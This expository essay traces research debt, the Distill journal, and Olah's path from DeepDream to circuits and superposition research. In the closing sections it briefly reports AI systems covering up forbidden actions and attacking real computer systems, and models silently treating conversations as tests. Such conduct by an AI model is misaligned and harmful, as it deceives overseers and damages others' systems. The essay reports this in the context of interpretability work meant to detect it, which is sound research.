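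Research debt takes several forms. Some ideas have no good explanation. Others are undigested, meaning that nobody has found their clearest form, or at least nobody has published it. Bad abstractions and notation also slow down everyone who has to use them. In *Research debt, double distilled* (2017), the blogger drossbucket thought Olah and Carter had put the point so well that there was little to add except a wish for the same thing in physics.

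The case for better explanation rests on the idea of interpretive labor, the effort it takes to get an idea from one mind to another. An author can do more of this work or leave more to the readers, but the author explains once, while every reader has to work through the explanation separately. If N researchers all want to follow each other's work, they write N explanations but read N(N − 1), so the reading grows roughly with N squared.

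Suppose a quick write-up takes 10 hours to write and 2 hours to read, while a careful one takes 30 hours to write and 1 hour to read.

| | 10 researchers | 100 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations to write | 10 | 100 |
| Explanations to read | 90 | 9,900 |
| Total hours with quick write-ups | 280 | 20,800 |
| Total hours with careful write-ups | 390 | 12,900 |

Careful writing wastes time in the small group but saves 7,900 hours in the large one. With these numbers, the extra 20 hours of writing save time overall once a paper has more than 20 readers. The argument is strong for ideas that a whole field uses, such as backpropagation, and weak for a paper that a handful of specialists will read. Olah and Carter also expect researchers to specialise when there is too much to read, which suggests that fields with bad explanations will split into smaller ones.

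In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah divided a good explanation into a clear way of thinking about the topic and good execution. He had little advice on the clear thinking, beyond staying annoyed with his own understanding until it felt right. On execution, he thought experts who work hard on an explanation often make it worse because they know the terms too well to notice how much a reader has to hold in mind, and they respond to complaints by adding more detail. They also forget that the reader may not know why the topic matters. Olah suggested diagrams, notes on equations, reminders in the margin and fewer new terms. The LSTM essay follows most of this advice. It gives the France example before introducing any gates, and it repeats its diagram so that readers don't have to remember how the parts connect.

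### Is distillation research?

Olah and Carter call the work of clearing the debt "research distillation" and claim it can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. They see it as a role in its own right, like that of the theorist or the experimentalist.

The convolution essay gives this modest support. Olah hadn't seen the version with a and b side by side before, and choosing it did more than polish the explanation, because it made two facts about convolution easy to see and prepared the way for extending convolution to groups. But mathematicians already had convolution on groups, and it took Cohen and Welling's design and experiments to show that networks could benefit from it. Distillation of this kind needs research skills but doesn't necessarily produce research results.

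To show what happens without good explanation, Olah cited an article by the mathematician William Thurston, which he read as an account of how to kill a field. Someone proves the accessible results quickly and explains them badly. Others can't build on work they don't understand, and they get no credit for redoing it.

Olah and Carter thought so few people distil research because those who want to do it lack support. Would-be distillers had no career path, nowhere to train and few role models, because their colleagues didn't count the work as a real contribution. Olah and Carter didn't think researchers disliked distilling. They also considered bad motives, such as wanting to make one's work look difficult or to keep competitors from understanding it. They granted that these motives exist but doubted that they drive most good researchers, while allowing that other fields might differ or that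 they themselves might not be cynical enough.

### Distill

The journal *Distill*, which grew partly out of the blog, was a direct attempt to change that. The LSTM essay had ended with attention, and a follow-up, *Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks*, appeared on the *Distill* site in 2016, while the project was still informal. *Distill* formally launched in March 2017, the same month as "Research Debt". According to the Wikipedia article *Distill (journal)*, Google, OpenAI, DeepMind and Y Combinator Research established it, and Olah, Carter and Arvind Satyanarayan of MIT were its editors-in-chief.

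The founders of *Distill* thought of the journal as an adapter that turned tutorials and interactive articles, including the interpretability work that became a large part of the journal, into peer-reviewed publications that a hiring committee would recognise. Publishing there required much more of authors than an ordinary paper does. They needed both scientific and design skills, and for some early articles the volunteer editors spent more than 50 hours helping with diagrams and writing.

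*Distill* (2018) reported in August 2018 that it had reached over a million readers and that its papers averaged 23 citations. That average would have put it in the top 2% of journals, though the editors called the comparison somewhat unfair because a small journal can more easily publish mostly influential papers. The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, called the launch overhyped and pointed out that most of the authors worked at Google. Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, replied that *Distill* didn't need to behave more like a traditional journal because people already took it seriously.

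On July 2, 2021, *Distill* (2021) announced a one-year hiatus that might last indefinitely, and it has not resumed regular publication. The editors wrote that they no longer believed their original theory that a journal would help these articles gain recognition from institutions. In their view, open-minded institutions judged good work on its merits wherever it appeared, and conservative ones were not persuaded by a journal as unusual as *Distill*. They had come to think that the main obstacle was the effort these articles take and the rare mix of skills they require. Olah had made the same point to 80,000 Hours. Even if a tutorial counts as a paper, a career-minded researcher will write an ordinary paper instead if the tutorial takes five times the work.

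The journal format made things harder, and several volunteers burned out. An editor who had spent weeks helping an author might then have to reject the article. Much of the small community that could write such articles was already on the editorial team, so outsiders saw editors publishing their own work and suspected corruption. The editors therefore held back several of their own articles that they thought readers would have valued.

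This counts against part of the diagnosis in "Research Debt", which treated lack of recognition as the deeper problem. *Distill* offered recognition but didn't attract enough people to do the work. This doesn't suggest that bad motives were to blame, though, since the editors met many authors who cared about explanation but found it exhausting. "Research Debt" had also asked for places to learn the craft and steady jobs doing it. *Distill* provided some training, which its editors considered its largest function behind the scenes, but volunteers did the teaching in their spare time. It's still unclear whether salaried editors or full-time distillers would have done better. The editors preferred that authors publish on separate websites, much as Olah had done on his blog.

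If effort is the obstacle, AI may change the trade-off between writers' effort and readers' time. In *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025), the Topos Institute started from research debt and *Distill* and expected a period of experiment with new technologies for helping readers understand research. Language models can already write an explanation in seconds. One AI-generated page, *Understanding LSTM Networks Summary*, condenses Olah's essay and reuses his examples about clouds and France, so the model had a good explanation to start from in that case. A model can also immediately answer a question like the fast.ai student's, without extra work by the author. If it halved all the reading times in the invented example, a careful write-up would need more than 40 readers, instead of 20, to save time overall.

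Private explanations do less to fix bad notation and undigested ideas, because researchers still have to use the field's shared terms when they read and write papers. A model might propose a better definition and save a distiller months of work, but other researchers would have to agree to use it.

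## From DeepDream to mechanistic interpretability

In June 2015, two months before the LSTM tutorial, Olah, then an intern, and two Google engineers published *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015). They used a network that recognised objects in photographs to alter photographs, turning clouds into animals. People soon called the method DeepDream, after the code that Google released.

### How DeepDream changes an image

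DeepDream changes the image and keeps the network's weights fixed, whereas training changes the weights and keeps the examples fixed. Suppose a neuron's output is 2x₁ − x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the brightness of two pixels. If both are 0.5, the output is 0.5. Its slope is 2 for the first pixel and −1 for the second. Adding a tenth of each slope to its pixel changes the pixels to 0.7 and 0.4, which raises the output to 1.

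DeepDream does this for a whole layer at once:

1. Run a photograph through the network up to a chosen layer.
2. Square every output of that layer and add up the squares to get a score.
3. Use backpropagation to find the slope of the score with respect to every pixel.
4. Shift each pixel a little in the direction that raises the score, then repeat.

Squaring gives the strongest responses the most influence. The slope of a² is 2a, so a neuron with an output of 3 counts three times as much as a neuron with an output of 1. If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, the neurons that respond to birds are already active, and the first change makes the cloud more birdlike. Those neurons then respond more strongly, and after many rounds a detailed bird appears in the sky. Early layers produce strokes and simple ornaments, while later ones produce whole objects. Animals kept appearing because the network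 had trained mostly on pictures of animals.

Mordvintsev and colleagues also started from random noise and altered it to strengthen the network's response for a single answer, such as "banana". This worked only when they required neighbouring pixels to be similar, as they are in real photographs. The pictures for "dumbbell" included muscular arms, a mistake that an accuracy score might not have exposed. The researchers guessed that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without someone holding it.

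A DeepDream picture mixes the responses of a whole layer, so it can't show what any one neuron does. In the 2017 *Distill* article "Feature Visualization", Olah, Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert started from noise and adjusted the image to raise the output of one neuron at a time. Google's "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" (2018) presented this method as a continuation of the research behind DeepDream, which had also inspired a small art movement.

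Olah's blog note *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) explains why it helps to build an image from scratch. A neuron that responds to photographs of dogs might detect the whole head, one ear, or something in the background that often appears with dogs. If the method produces a complete head with the eyes and ears in the right places, the neuron probably responds to heads, because each part of the image is there to raise its output. The exceptions come from the researchers' rules for making the image look natural, such as the one about neighbouring pixels.

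### Circuits in an image network

By 2020 Olah was at OpenAI, still studying InceptionV1, the 2014 Google network behind DeepDream. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) made three claims about neural networks. The first was that networks consist of features, which represent properties of the input such as a curve or a dog's head. Each feature is a direction in a layer's outputs, often a single neuron. The second was that weights connect features into circuits, which carry out computations that people can identify. The third, universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

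The researchers called the claims speculative and compared them to three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong. The strongest evidence for features came from curve detectors, a family of neurons that each respond to curves at a different angle. When the researchers rotated an image, one neuron's response faded as the next one's grew. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it behaved much like the original. They had only anecdotal evidence for universality, mainly that detectors for curves and a few other simple patterns turned up in several image networks.

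In their car circuit, a neuron in a middle layer of InceptionV1 detects cars by combining the previous layer's detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels. The weights depend on position, so windows raise the neuron's output at the top of its patch of the image and lower it at the bottom, while wheels do the opposite. The table leaves out the body detector and uses made-up weights of 1 and −1, followed by max(0, z).

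| Image | Windows | Wheels | Weighted sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright car | top | bottom | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 |
| Upside-down car | bottom | top | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0 |
| Office building | top and bottom | none | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |

An explanation at this level makes testable predictions. For example, swapping the top and bottom weights should produce a detector for upside-down cars.

Other neurons responded to several different things. One neuron in a later layer responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic. They make circuits hard to interpret because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible connections.

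The car circuit suggested a reason for the mixing. In the layer after the car detector, the network spread its car feature over neurons that mostly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and proposed that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons. Three features can share two neurons (without the non-linear step) if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, −0.87)

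The reading for a feature is the sum of each output times the feature's matching coordinate, or zero if that sum is negative. If only a is present, the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If a and b are both present, the outputs add up to (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so a and b each seem half as strong as they are. The trick therefore works best for features that rarely occur together, such as cars and dogs. Spaces with many dimensions can hold a huge number of almost perpendicular directions, which reduces the interference.

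### Easier than neuroscience?

*Zoom In* proposed studying networks the way biologists study organisms. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Olah listed six reasons his job was easier than a neuroscientist's. Several depend on the small image networks he was studying at the time.

| Advantage | Small image network | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Recording every neuron | Researchers can use millions of images, with no noise | Still possible, but more expensive |
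| Seeing every connection and its weight | Researchers can read some circuits directly | True for anyone who has the weights, but there are billions of them |
| Many neurons share the same weights | InceptionV1 has about 1,000 distinct neurons for early vision | All positions in a text share weights, but a model can still have over a million distinct neurons |
| Creating an input that activates a neuron | Pixels can change gradually | Words can't, so the method is harder to use |
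| Switching off or editing neurons | Easy | Still easy |
| Studying the same network as everyone else | InceptionV1 is public and never changes | Outsiders lack the weights of the leading closed models, and developers often replace them |

The third advantage has shrunk the most. Olah contrasted InceptionV1's 1,000 neurons with about 150 million in the first visual area of the human brain, and concluded that researchers could study every neuron in the model. The largest Gemma 3 model, an open language model from Google, has about 1.3 million neurons. One person who spent ten minutes on each and worked 40 hours a week would need more than a century to study them all.

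### Taking language models apart

Olah co-founded Anthropic in 2021, and that year Nelson Elhage and colleagues there looked for circuits in transformers with at most two layers. These models used only attention, which avoided the problem of polysemantic neurons. In the two-layer models they found a circuit that continues repeated text. If "Mr Dursley" has appeared once and "Mr" appears again, the circuit predicts "Dursley". One attention component labels each word with the word before it. A second component finds the word labeled "Mr", which is "Dursley", and copies it into the prediction.

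Larger models also have layers of ordinary neurons. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues showed that small artificial networks learn superposition when they have to store many features that rarely occur together. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues tried to undo this in a one-layer language model. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the outputs of 512 neurons as a list of more than 4,000 numbers, nearly all zero for any given word, and then to reconstruct the original outputs from that list. Many entries in the list matched a recognisable feature, such as DNA sequences or Hebrew text. In 2024, the same method extracted millions of features from a full-size Claude model. The reconstruction is only approximate, though, so the list doesn't fully explain the original outputs.

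In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published attribution graphs, which trace how features affect each other as a model answers one prompt. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, although the graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

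The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs describe a substitute model made of extracted features, which may work differently from the original. They also treat attention patterns as fixed, so they don't explain why the model attended to one word instead of another.

### The dispute over superposition

Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs are both based on the assumption that a network's own neurons are a poor place to look for features. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this assumption rested on a mistake that was partly his own. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis. Cammarata worked with Olah on the car circuit in 2019 and is now at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

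His first argument is about that circuit. He and Olah had thought the network stored the car feature among the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. But Cammarata says that no later neuron reads that combination and that he knows of no other published circuit of the same kind. He has also reinterpreted the neuron that responded to cats and cars. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reported that he now thinks it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. *Zoom In* had explicitly ruled out such a shared feature because the neuron's visualization showed eyes, whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. A V shape is also a less obvious explanation for the legs.

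The retraining experiment is more persuasive. In the original InceptionV1, almost no neuron in the last layer was easy to interpret. Cammarata made ordinary improvements to the network's design, retrained it at the same size on the same data, and judged 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons easily interpretable. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixing, a network of the same size should have had the same problem. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller networks, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while the larger networks had separate neurons for specific kinds.

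Cammarata audited Qwen3-32B, an open language model, counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. About 90% of these outputs had one main job, roughly 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. He thinks most apparent mixtures arise when a neuron's job spreads to related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw the neuron only after training might well call those inputs unrelated.

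Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and admits that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and whether the count includes weak responses. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and steam engines.

According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, found it interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Researchers have no agreed way to measure that percentage, but the estimate points to a gap in Cammarata's case, since a person can know what each neuron responds to without knowing how the neurons produce an answer together.

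inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, put numbers on part of this gap. A technical paper from Goodfire had kept only the most active neurons for each word or word fragment and set the rest to zero. In one model, keeping about 8% of the neurons under test raised the prediction error by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai applied the same error limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 because the largest model has so many more. This doesn't refute Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one job, and inneratom-ai plans a separate test of that. But even if the claim is right, a full explanation of one predicted word in the largest model could involve hundreds of thousands of neurons.

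Linda Linsefors took a position between the two sides. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), she expects superposition in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer of a transformer reads and adds to, but not in the neurons. She argues that the stream needs compression more than the neurons do, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If she is right, neurons can be as clean as Cammarata believes, but the information passing between layers still needs untangling.

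### Away from full explanation

While Cammarata was becoming more optimistic about fully explaining a network, two of the largest interpretability teams were making that goal a lower priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 1, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and that it wanted to measure progress by experiment. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda's first example was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers had suppressed internal signals connected with testing and checked whether the model behaved worse, which didn't require a full account of how it worked.

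Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3 that the team now favoured work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss more. Another was that AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to find out why.

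By May 2026, this work had moved far from circuits. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains one copy of a language model to turn a list of numbers from inside the model into a written description, and a second copy to recover the numbers from the description alone. The more accurate the recovery, the more information the description must carry. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions helped auditors find cases where the model treated a conversation as a test without mentioning it in its output.

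The training doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. *Zoom In* studied the weights that compute features, whereas a description may reveal what information a layer holds but doesn't identify the weights that computed it.

### Is the blog a root of the field?

The best argument for counting the blog among the origins of mechanistic interpretability is that Olah kept asking what happens inside neural networks. He asked it in his 2014 and 2015 essays, in *Zoom In*, and in *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, another interview from 2021. *Zoom In* also defined features as directions, much as the July 2014 essay had treated gender as a direction, though that idea came from other researchers' work on word vectors.

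Like the blog essays, *Zoom In* is a web article built around figures, and Anthropic's team publishes its circuits research in a similar format on its own site. Some of the same people were also involved. Olah thanked Dario Amodei, later Anthropic's chief executive, in both the 2014 topology essay and *Zoom In*, and Shan Carter co-wrote both "Research Debt" and *Zoom In*. These links show that some of Olah's relationships lasted, but they are weak evidence of where the field's ideas came from.

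The methods came mostly from outside the blog. Olah got little out of topology, and *Zoom In* dates his first attempts to explain neurons through their weights to 2018, three years after the last of the thirteen essays. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues in Montreal created images to activate chosen neurons in 2009, five years before the blog's first essay. *Inceptionism* points to four earlier works on producing images from a network. *Zoom In* borrows several of its tests for curve detectors from visual neuroscience, and acknowledges that other researchers had suggested versions of its claims about features and universality.

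Whether the blog is a root of mechanistic interpretability also depends on what the term means. Researchers widely credit Olah with coining it. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who published a history of the term in 2024, found that people use it in several ways. Some reserve it for research that establishes cause and effect inside a network, while others apply it to any study of a network's internals. It can also mean a particular community that developed separately from an older one studying language models. Research on networks' internals began before Olah started blogging, so the blog can't be the root of the field if the term covers all such research. It is more plausibly a root of the community, which formed largely around the circuits work that Olah led.
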